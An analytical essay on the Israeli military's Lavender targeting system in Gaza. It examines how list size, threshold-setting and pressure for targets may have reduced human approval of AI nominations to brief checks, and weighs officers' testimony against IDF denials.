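# Lavender and the human check: how volume, speed and trust in averages can empty an approval

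## What Lavender is and what a human approval is meant to do

Lavender is a computer system that the Israeli military has used in the Gaza Strip during the war that began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement then governing Gaza, attacked southern Israel. Israeli intelligence officers who worked with the system say it rates almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People with high ratings become candidates for air strikes. Lavender became publicly known on 3 April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six of these officers in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds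 on each name before authorising a bombing.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this description. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. The army has held to that position. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ben Kimon (2026) reported its latest denial, a response to a documentary that Abraham co-directed. Outsiders therefore know about the scoring from the officers, from public remarks by Israeli commanders and from researchers who have pieced the two together without access to the software.

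### The score and the list

Lavender relies on surveillance data. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak list satellite images, phone locations, communications and their metadata, payments, drone footage and family relations among the data that Israel holds on Gaza. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, dates Lavender to 2020 and reports that a person's score could rise for reasons such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or being named in Hamas files.

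Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or a closely related system. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers start with a set of people whom the army already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabeled, because nobody has established which of the roughly 2.3 million residents are civilians and which are undiscovered militants. The algorithm looks for characteristics that the labeled group shares, then rates everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble that group.

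A high score thus means that a person resembles the known cases in the data, which can happen for innocent reasons. The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. The scores also depend on whom the engineers put into the starting set. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the set included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

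Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system nominates a person, to turn the scores into a list. A nomination is a person or place that a system or an analyst puts forward as a possible target. According to the accounts that Human Rights Watch reviewed, officers set the threshold, and the number of names changed with it, peaking at 37,000. Lowering the threshold would normally find more militants but also include more people who are not militants. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the same link in medicine, where a program tuned to find more of the cancerous spots in photographs of skin will usually also flag more harmless ones.

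Most accounts of Lavender also describe two other systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender suggests people. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home.

### Where a person comes in

All three tools are decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) also puts Lavender in this class, as a tool for nominating targets. None of the three fires anything, and they are not autonomous weapons under the definition that Human Rights Watch uses, which covers systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. This classification does not establish how much the person contributes to the decision. SIPRI (2025),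 a Swedish peace research institute, compared decision-support systems with autonomous weapons and found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions.

Such software is used under approval-based oversight, in which a machine recommends and nothing happens until a person agrees. The reviewer is whoever must approve or reject the nomination. The IDF (2024) says its process involves more than one person. An intelligence analyst identifies the target after an independent examination, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. An army spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) that April also said that every target needs both an intelligence officer and a field commander. The officers who spoke to Abraham do not deny that a person approved the names, but they say that the identity check for alleged junior militants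 had shrunk to making sure the target was a man.

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, gives these people three duties. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids a strike when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to keep civilian harm as low as possible. A reviewer looking at a Lavender nomination is dealing mainly with distinction, because he has to decide whether the person belongs to an armed group at all.

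How much a reviewer can do about it depends partly on which answers the arrangement allows. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify such arrangements, treating the human as something that a program consults at certain points. One example is a route planner in a car. The planner may offer one route, which the driver can only accept or refuse. The paper calls this trivial monitoring, since the driver can stop the process but not otherwise change its output. The planner may instead offer several routes and let the driver pick. Or driver and planner may work out the journey together, going back and forth over when to leave and where to stop, which the paper calls involved interaction.

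In the army's account of Lavender, the analyst does his own research and consults the database as one aid among others, which comes close to involved interaction. In the officers' account, the reviewer receives a name and says yes or no. Both are humans in the loop, so we can learn very little from that phrase alone about how a particular name reached a commander. Chiodo and colleagues still consider the power to stop a crucial safety role. A timely refusal would spare a person whom the system had marked in error, but the reviewer needs some reason to refuse.

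### Measuring the reviewer apart from the machine

The machine's precision is the share of its nominations that are correct. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. People easily confuse the two, because high precision makes any reviewer's record look good.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are wrong. Its precision is 90%, the figure that the officers say an internal check produced for Lavender. If a reviewer approves all 1,000, then 90% of his approvals are correct, but that figure would be the same without his review. He has rejected none of the 100 wrong nominations, so his catch rate is zero.

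The catch rate has a weakness of its own, however, since a reviewer can raise it by rejecting names blindly. It needs to stand next to the number of correct nominations that he throws out. Here are four imaginary reviewers, all given the same 1,000 nominations:

| Reviewer | Correct ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Catch rate | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 0% | 90% |
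| Rejects half at random | 450 | 50 | 50% | 90% |
| Rejects 50 wrong ones and nothing else | 900 | 50 | 50% | 94.7% |
| Rejects 90 wrong ones and 90 correct ones | 810 | 10 | 90% | 98.8% |

An organisation that tracks only the last column cannot distinguish the reviewer who approves everything from the one who tosses a coin. It will also undervalue the reviewer who rejects 50 wrong nominations and nothing else, because he halves the number of people wrongly approved but moves the last column by less than five points.

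The same arithmetic applies to the check the officers described. If ten of the 100 wrong names were women (an invented number), a reviewer who only confirmed that each target was male would catch those ten and miss the 90 men, a catch rate of 10%. Working out a real catch rate is much harder, because somebody must first establish which nominations were wrong, independently of both the machine and the reviewer. That also requires a settled test of what "wrong" means. One of Abraham's sources doubted that there was one for Lavender, calling the line between belonging to Hamas and merely helping it "a vague boundary."

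### Four jobs for an approval

Catching errors is the obvious reason to have a reviewer, but not the only one. Crootof and colleagues, who are legal scholars, list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a human in the loop, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and preserving jobs. They complain that policymakers rarely say which reasons they have in mind, and without knowing that, nobody can judge whether adding the human worked. Four of these reasons matter most for Lavender, and each requires something quite different from the reviewer.

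To catch the machine's errors, a reviewer needs something to compare the nomination with, such as the intercepts or images behind the score. According to the officers, the army did not require them to examine this raw intelligence once it had approved general use of Lavender's lists. A reviewer who sees only a name and a high score has no grounds for disagreeing with the score, however conscientious he is.

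Adding knowledge that the machine lacks is a slightly different task. Crootof and colleagues call it situational tailoring, and it is needed when the output is correct on its own terms but wrong for the case at hand. A phone may have belonged to a Hamas member when the data was collected. If he has since given it to his brother, rechecking the old records will not reveal this, but an analyst who hears an unfamiliar voice on the line may realise what has happened. The officers said that phones passed on in this way were a common source of mistakes. To catch them, the reviewer needs fresh information from outside the system and enough familiarity with the case to see that it matters.

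An approval can also be there to slow the process down. Crootof and colleagues call this friction. It can have some value even when the reviewer notices nothing, because it limits how many irreversible acts can follow from one bad setting before someone catches the error. The limit depends on how long each review takes. One person can review 1,000 nominations in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, at half an hour each. Whether that delay is a safeguard or a defect depends on what one wants from the process. In a 2021 book on military AI, Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposed a machine to relieve it.

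The last job of a human approval is to make someone answerable. A program cannot stand trial, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. This is the easiest of the four jobs to do on paper, because a 20-second approval can put a responsible person's name on a decision while catching almost no mistakes, adding nothing and hardly slowing anyone down.

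This kind of answerability can protect the system. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when a machine fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash, so that the faulty machine stays in use. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the two helmsmen realising, and the notice showing which station had control was in type too small for either of them to notice. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers.

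The conditions for effective oversight help show when it is reasonable to hold a reviewer answerable for what he approved. Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier work that sets four. The overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on his own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. An officer who could reject any name on the list would have the power to intervene, but he would have trouble understanding the system adequately if he had never seen why the name was there.

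## How good the evidence is: the officers' testimony and the army's reply

No outsider has seen the records of how Israeli officers reviewed Lavender's nominations. The claim that the check took seconds comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously, and the army answers it mainly by citing its own written procedures. Those procedures show only what the army told soldiers to do, whereas the soldiers can describe what they and the people around them did.

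### Who spoke, and what they could have seen

According to +972 Magazine, all six officers in the 2024 report served during the war and were directly involved in using AI to produce targets. Yuval Abraham identified them by initials or short descriptions. A. and B. worked in target operations rooms, C. had used several of the automated programs, and one source had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender. B., whom the magazine describes as a senior officer, supplied much of the account of the review, including the 20-second figure.

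Not every claim comes from all six officers. Three said they had seen the army bomb a family home and later learned that the target was not inside. Two gave different figures for how many civilians the army would accept killing alongside one junior militant, 20 and 15. Only B. gave the 20-second figure.

Their reasons for talking also varied. B. said he had come to believe that the bombing endangered Israelis in the long run, because it gave bereaved families in Gaza a motive to join Hamas. Another source came forward because of one strike. Officers had located the target at home at eight in the evening, but by the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning, he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

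The witnesses defended some of the army's practices and arguments. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source defended the minimal checks, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. All six accepted, to some degree, the army's point that Hamas operates from among civilians. People who wanted to invent an accusation would have had little reason to defend the conduct they described, so the witnesses' candour makes them more credible, though it does not show that they understood the whole process.

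One gap in their knowledge is especially important. The sources said that the army had stopped its usual follow-up after strikes on junior suspects, in which analysts would listen to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. They often did not know whether the target himself had been in the house. An officer in that position can say how he checked a name, but he cannot say how often the check let a wrong one through. (The army denies ignoring the results of its strikes and says its assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.)

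The other large body of testimony is NAZA, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. Its title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage, the harm to civilians that planners expect from a strike. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers who had worked behind screens, mainly in prestigious units. Some spoke out of guilt or shame, others out of pride in their professional achievements. All feared retaliation, and the directors concealed their identities. The directors also chose not to dwell on the soldiers' motives. That is understandable in a film about the people who died, but viewers would want to know a witness's motives.

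Some of the six witnesses in the Lavender report are probably among the film's 24, so the total is between 24 and 30. Abraham and Szor say they published some of the film's testimony almost immediately, in investigative reports for +972 Magazine, its Hebrew partner Local Call and the Guardian, and the Lavender report fits that description. The same journalist gathered the testimony for both, so the film does not independently confirm the report. The Guardian's coverage in April 2024 was not a separate source either. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, the six had testified to Abraham, and the Guardian received their accounts before publication.

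### What other reporters found

Two American newspapers published their own investigations in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), in the New York Times, drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times about long-standing databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. This is close to the army's own description of the databases, but the Times's account of the review is closer to Abraham's. At least eight officers said that checking varied from unit to unit. Some units would confirm a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his own role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers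 said that in other units it was enough that Lavender listed him.

Kingsley's reporting supports the main allegation of +972 Magazine's 2024 report but narrows it. The magazine had described a sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, while Kingsley found that some units did so and others did not. The army told the Times that the practice was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

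In a longer reply a month later, IDF (2025) pointed out that the claim came from three officers out of more than a hundred interviewees. That ratio is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the hundred would have had no occasion to check a Lavender nomination. About 25 of them worked on targets, and nobody has published how many of those had checked one. If only five had, the three officers would be a majority of them.

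The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the army's AI systems and obtained some documents. Three of these people described Lavender as a program that scores people, which agrees with Abraham's sources and goes beyond what the Times reported. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and two people told the Post that it cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

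That last detail matches B.'s account almost exactly, but we should be careful about how much weight we give it. It comes from one person, eight months after +972 Magazine had published the same claim, and because everyone involved is anonymous, outsiders cannot rule out that one of Abraham's six sources also talked to the Post or the Times. These investigations do more than repeat the 2024 report because they include new material, such as the change from two pieces of intelligence to one and the differences between units. Both details also complicate the story, as one would expect if the reporters had talked to people in different places.

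The Times established from military orders, which it verified with officers, that the army's leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. One of Abraham's anonymous sources had given the same number in April, when the order was still secret. This is a reason to take the other testimony seriously, but it does not confirm anything about the checking of names. The IDF disputes what such numbers mean, saying that they help determine how senior the approving commander must be and that every strike still needs its own assessment.

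Some claims in the film lack this kind of support. One interviewee alleged that the army approved a strike that could have killed 500 civilians. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports the army's reply that the claim is false and has no evidence behind it, and that nobody can independently verify the man's service or role. The Times did report a limit of 500, but that was the total number of civilians that all strikes in a single day could endanger. The limit was set by an order of 8 October, which the army lifted two days later. The testimony about Lavender is considerably better supported than the claim about this strike, so doubts about the strike are not in themselves a reason to doubt that testimony.

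### What the army denies

The army has added to its first reply several times since April 2024. In its explainer, first published in June 2024 and updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF says that an analyst may not identify someone as a legitimate target solely because he appears in the database. On 11 September 2026, the day after the premiere, the army said in a statement, which it published in full, that only human personnel select and approve strikes. On 1 October it issued a seven-point rebuttal. According to Ben Kimon, one point was that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", and another repeated that Lavender is a database for analysts, not a list of approved targets.

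Much of the army's reply is compatible with what the officers said. They never claimed that Lavender ordered strikes by itself, and an army can truthfully deny that a machine selects targets independently even if a person selects them by only glancing at a name. Calling Lavender a database doesn't contradict the officers either, because a database can store a score next to each name.

The two sides contradict each other on one point, whether the army uses a program that predicts who is a militant. Abraham's sources and the Post's three sources describe such a program, but the IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use one. In its later explainer and its seven points of October 2026, the army rejected the idea that AI selects targets by itself. It did not repeat the broader denial about prediction, but it has not withdrawn it.

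Another difficulty is that the army mostly answers a question about conduct by describing what its rules require. Under its directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations", and its regulations do not permit technology to replace human judgement. The explainer refers to the regulations "in force" without specifying which ones applied in late October 2023, when the officers say the checks became so thin. The army says its targeting processes existed before and after the Hamas attack, but also that it had to adjust its operational regulations immediately in response to the invasion. Only the text of the orders from those weeks would show whether the rules for identifying people changed.

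In *Expedient or Reckless?*, published soon after the first report, war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two accounts. He proposed that the army correctly describes what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe how colleagues used the tools under pressure. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that Elliott was treating anonymous press sources' accounts as established fact, when those sources might or might not have extensive personal knowledge. This objection was strong in April 2024, when all the testimony had come through one journalist. It became weaker that December, but the Times's finding that units differed also means that Elliott's hypothesis cannot describe the whole army.

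The army came closest to addressing the allegation in January 2025. The IDF wrote that it was "currently unaware" of cases in which a listing in Lavender had been enough, and that any such case would breach its protocols. It suggested that the interviewees might not have known about later oversight by commanders that could have stopped a wrongful strike. This answer is more careful than a flat denial, because the army does not claim to have searched its files and found no such cases.

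### The argument over the witnesses

By the autumn of 2026 the army's reply focused on the people in the film. In its September statement, the IDF said that it could not verify their identities or even whether they had served, and that some of their claims concerned strategy that junior soldiers would not know about. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that senior officers also resented that the directors had not shown them the film in time to answer specific allegations.

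Two weeks later the criticism had changed. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) quotes a military official as saying that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first and had no access to the rest. The army could not establish the interviewees' identities, so it is hard to see how it could know this unless it was inferring their jobs from what they said on screen. The official rebuttal of 1 October was more cautious. According to Ben Kimon, it said that the interviewees "usually" refer to limited, initial stages that deal with intelligence, and that "in various cases" they speculate about the others.

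The Guardian, which produced the film with James Wilson, replied the same day. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, quotes the newspaper as rejecting the portrayal of all participants as "junior-ranking officers involved only in the early stages of the targeting process". It said the participants included people who had worked in intelligence, operations and final authorisation.

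Zlochin is not persuaded. He notes that the Guardian's review and interview had presented the film as the testimony of intelligence officers, and that the directors say most of the soldiers worked in intelligence. He also cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a rebuttal based on his own experience of strike discussions during the war. But "most" of 24 people could leave as many as 11 who did something else, so the Guardian and its critic may both be right. Unless viewers know which statements come from people who took part in final authorisation, they cannot tell whether someone who approved strikes has confirmed what the intelligence officers say about them.

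The army's criticism of the witnesses has less force for Lavender than for the rest of the film. An intelligence officer is poorly placed to say why a commander approved a strike or what a military lawyer advised, but he can say how he checked a name, because that happens at the intelligence stage. Even witnesses who had worked only at that stage would be the right people to ask about it. Miron's experience has the opposite limitation. Someone who sits in strike discussions can see what happens to a target once it arrives, but not necessarily how an analyst several steps earlier decided that the man was a militant.

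Witnesses who worked at an early stage cannot tell us whether anyone checked the identification again later. B. is describing his own work when he says that he approved a name in seconds. But the army's objection applies in full to a source's claim that nothing existed to catch a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake, because that claim also covers other people's work.

### What the 20 seconds measured

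In his fuller account, B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target checking only that it was a man, and that he did dozens of these checks a day. The officers assumed that a woman was probably a mistake, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in them. If the target was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage", in the English wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. People often quote the 20 seconds as the time an Israeli officer took to decide on a bombing. The opening of the 2024 report encourages this reading, since it gives "20 seconds" for each target "before authorizing a bombing".

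The 20 seconds in the testimony covered only the identity check, not the whole decision to strike. Officers then put the name into a tracking system, waited for an alert that the man was at home, chose a munition and made a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the strike's harm to civilians and civilian property. Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb.

This correction helps the army less than it might seem to, because a collateral damage estimate does not test who the target is. It counts only the other people likely to be in the building, on the assumption that the target is a militant. The officers said that the estimate was itself largely automatic in these weeks. Software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled, so a house of ten counted as five if half the area had left. Kingsley heard about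 a very similar method from 17 soldiers and officials. If the estimate for a house is five civilians, and that count is correct, but Lavender has marked the wrong man, then six civilians are at risk and the military advantage that is supposed to justify the strike does not exist.

The figure also describes only one class of target, over a period of weeks or perhaps months. The short check applied to low-ranking suspects, not to senior commanders. According to +972 Magazine, officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, after an internal check of a sample of names. By April 2024 the sources were saying the army no longer mass-produced targets among low-ranking suspects in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

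We also don't know how typical B. was. The Washington Post reports that analysts vetting nominations from Lavender and the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. Even the shortest of these reviews is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Both reports could be accurate if the Post's range describes analysts who examined some intelligence and B.'s unit had stopped doing so, or if the Post's sources timed the whole vetting process and B. timed only part of it. We don't know which explanation is right, but 20 seconds can't be presented as an average for the army.

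By B.'s account, each check took 20 seconds, so sixty would take 20 minutes. If he did dozens a day, the male-or-female check would have filled only a small part of his shift, so the number of names does not by itself explain why he spent so little time on each. His explanation was that officers had found Lavender to be right most of the time. The protocol then asked them to confirm only one fact, which gave them no reason to take longer.

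Elliott noticed in April 2024 that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second review. None of the army's later replies, up to and including the seven points of October 2026, gives a review time. This omission is not an admission, but the army could publish a better figure if it wanted to rebut this one.

### What would settle it

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without full access to the army's systems. The army says it cannot examine the relevance, knowledge or credibility of anonymous sources. That objection is reasonable when a claim depends on one person's memory of one event, but it is weaker when the claim is about a practice that some units supposedly followed for weeks, because the army could look for the practice without knowing who had talked.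 It could draw a random sample of target files from October and November 2023 and count how many contain any intelligence about the person besides his entry in Lavender.

| Subject | Both sides accept | Still in dispute | Records that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It brings together data on suspected militants for intelligence staff | Whether it predicts who is a militant | The software's documentation and stored outputs |
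| Who approves | A person approves each target | Whether that person examined the evidence | Target files and logs of what analysts opened |
| The rule | Lavender began as an aid to analysts | Whether commanders later allowed a listing to be enough | Orders and procedures in force from October 2023 |
| Time per name | Nothing: the army has given no figure | Whether B.'s 20 seconds was common | Time stamps on approvals, by unit |
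| After the identity check | Procedure requires a collateral damage estimate before a strike | Whether anyone checked the identity again | Names that later officers rejected, with reasons |
| The film's witnesses | Many describe intelligence work | Whether some took part in final authorisation | Service records, matched in confidence to the testimony |

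## How demand for targets can lengthen the list and shorten the check

The officers who described the short identity check also described constant pressure for more targets, and B. linked the two. Commanders wanted more strikes than the existing list allowed, so officers widened it. The people checking the list then had more names to get through and less time for each. There is good evidence that commanders wanted more targets and that the list grew, but it is much less clear whether the length of the list explains a check of 20 seconds.

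### The demand for more targets

The example involving the most senior officials comes from a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers the air force had struck 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

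Ben Daniel takes the exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* credits it to the journalist Nahum Barnea, dates the meeting to 9 October 2023 and gives the number as 1,500 targets per day, not 1,500 in all. Both versions seem to come from the same report of a closed meeting, so neither independently confirms the other.

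If the report is accurate, approval limited the bombing at that point, because Halevi had enough aircraft but too few approved targets. By the same account, Netanyahu was ready to do without targets altogether instead of asking for faster approvals. Nobody has published an order that connects this meeting with Lavender, and the officers say the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists came nearly two weeks later. The exchange is evidence of what the government wanted, but it does not show how that demand reached the officers who checked names.

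Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap and that the shortage of targets ended within a month. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) lists command centres, weapons depots, launch posts and tunnels alongside militants, so this total is not a count of people whom Lavender nominated.

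The bombing was fastest at the start, before officers had permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. On Ben Daniel's figures, the air force struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days. The IDF (2023) reported a total of more than 11,000 on 1 November, which works out at roughly 410 a day between the cabinet meeting and that date. The pace over the following nine days was about 440. If the targeting software affected the total, it probably did so by keeping the pace above 400 a day after the army had used up the targets it had prepared before the war.

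"We finished our targets very quickly," B. told +972 Magazine, and he said superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. On days when no remaining name had a high enough score, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold.

A source in an earlier investigation by the same magazine described similar pressure around the Gospel, which nominates buildings. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", and reports him saying that there was no time to look deeply into each one. He said that people had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new systems could produce 100 in a day. None of these sources describes a fixed daily quota. But an analyst whose superiors judge him by his count has some of the same reasons to hurry, because every nomination he rejects lowers the count, even when he is right to reject it.

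Commanders also press for targets where no AI is involved. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans that publishes soldiers' testimony, quotes a soldier who took a list of targets to his superiors for preliminary approval. They sent it back because it was too short. He was choosing buildings from aerial footage and did not know whether there were civilians inside. In *He just came over with an urge to take down targets*, a testimony from the 2014 war, another soldier complains about an intelligence officer who had that urge.

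The demand for more targets existed before Lavender, but Lavender made it much easier to meet. The soldier with the aerial footage had to find each extra building himself, which put some limit on how many he could add, whereas an officer who lowers a threshold adds thousands of names at once.

### From commanders to junior militants

The list first grew because the army changed its policy. In earlier wars, according to +972 Magazine's sources, a "human target" meant a senior militant whom the army's legal rules allowed it to kill at home even with civilians around. To get one approved, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find his address and contact details, and find out when he was at home. The list had a few dozen people on it, so intelligence staff could handle each of them individually. After 7 October the army decided that every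 member of the armed wing was a human target, whatever his rank.

An early report from outside Abraham's circle points the same way. On 12 October 2023, almost six months before Lavender became public, Limor wrote in *From Iran and Hezbollah to Gaza and Lebanon* (2023) that officials were planning to bomb thousands of targets, including individuals who had until then enjoyed immunity. He does not say in that passage who they were or how the army would find them, but he described a wider class of human targets before any controversy over AI gave people a reason to shape their accounts.

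Adding junior operatives gave reviewers more names to check and less information to check each new name against. B. explained that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. An analyst checking a senior commander could compare the nomination with an existing file. For many juniors, the analyst presumably had little besides the surveillance data that had produced the score.

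The officers disagree about how long the army used the longer list. One said that in the first two weeks officers put several thousand people into the home-tracking programs, among them Hamas's elite Nukhba fighters, its anti-tank operatives and everyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later, he said, they were adding everyone Lavender had marked. But Officer E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

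E.'s dates are hard to reconcile with those of his colleagues. They say the general approval of Lavender's lists came at about the time he says the bombing of juniors was ending. E. and his colleagues may have served in places that went through these phases at different times, or one of them may be misremembering. If E. is right, most of the 37,000 names may never have reached a reviewer. That number was the most people the system marked at one time. Nobody has shown that officers checked all of them, let alone that the army attacked them all.

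B. said they ran out of targets quickly, whereas C. said the targets never ended, because another 36,000 were always waiting. Both can be true, because the air force could bomb a man on the list only when he was at home and the collateral damage estimate was within the limit in force. B. said that after the first week the army cut the limit for a junior militant from 15 civilians to five, which made attacks "really difficult" when the whole family was at home. The army later raised the limit again.

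A limit on civilian deaths could itself increase the demand for names, though none of the officers draws this connection. Suppose commanders want 100 strikes a night. If one name in ten is usable on a given night, officers need 1,000 names in the tracking system. If a stricter limit makes only one in twenty usable, they need 2,000. The limit protects families in the houses that the army then leaves alone, but unless commanders also accept fewer strikes, it gives officers a reason to identify targets less strictly.

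### What a lower threshold adds to the list

B. described two ways of making Lavender mark more people. Officers could accept a lower score, which brings in people who resemble known militants less closely, or they could define a Hamas operative more broadly. When they broadened the definition, B. said, the machine started bringing up civil defence staff and police officers, who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

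A broader definition is harder to notice in the statistics than a lower cutoff score. If the definition includes police officers, a police officer on the list counts as a correct nomination, so measured precision need not fall. Lowering the cutoff under the same definition should show up as more errors, if somebody looks for them.

An invented example shows how quickly errors can build up. Suppose a system scores 500,000 people, 30,000 of whom are members of an armed group. With a strict threshold, it lists 12,000 members and 470 other people. Officers then loosen the threshold twice.

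| | Members | Others | Total names | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 12,000 | 470 | 12,470 | 96% |
| Looser threshold | 24,000 | 4,700 | 28,700 | 84% |
| *Names added by the first loosening* | 12,000 | 4,230 | 16,230 | 74% |
| Looser still | 27,000 | 23,500 | 50,500 | 53% |
| *Names added by the second loosening* | 3,000 | 18,800 | 21,800 | 14% |

The first loosening of the threshold doubles the number of members on the list and multiplies the number of non-members by ten. The looser threshold wrongly lists only 1% of non-members, but there are nearly sixteen non-members for every member. Nearly everyone added by the second loosening is a non-member, because most members are already on the list.

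The 84% for the looser list is an average across two groups, the people on the strict list and the 16,230 additions. If an army running short of targets has already attacked the people on the strict list, its reviewers are working through the additions, of which 74% are correct. An officer who remembers 96% from the first weeks, or who knows the 84% for the list as a whole, will overestimate how many of the names in front of him are correct.

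How accurate the real Lavender's list could have remained as it grew depends partly on how many militants there were to find. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF has hit 15,000 targets in Gaza since start of war* gives pre-war estimates of 15,000 to 50,000 militants in Hamas and Islamic Jihad. If there were 30,000, a list of 37,000 people could have been at most 81% correct, even if it included every militant in Gaza. If there were 15,000, it could have been at most 41% correct. With 50,000, the whole list could in principle have been right. If the 90% precision that the officers reported for a sample also held for the list at its peak, there must have been at least 33,300 militants in Gaza. Unless there were many more than that, the army would have had to find all or nearly all of them. The 90% figure could still hold under a broader definition of membership, but then part of the list would consist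 of the people B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on.

To set a threshold sensibly, engineers need to know how many wrong names they will add each time they lower it, which requires examples of people known not to be militants. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, on Israel's use of an earlier targeting system, the Gospel, in the 2021 conflict. According to the report, the system had plenty of data on targets but lacked data on things that human analysts had decided were not targets.

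That report concerned the Gospel, but the method that Human Rights Watch attributes to Lavender has a similar gap, because it starts from known militants and leaves everyone else unlabeled. Its operators can see at once how many names a lower threshold adds. To find out how many of those names are wrong, people have to investigate a sample, and do so again whenever the threshold changes. The officers described one check of a sample, before the general approval, and none mentioned a new check for the days when they attacked at a lower threshold.

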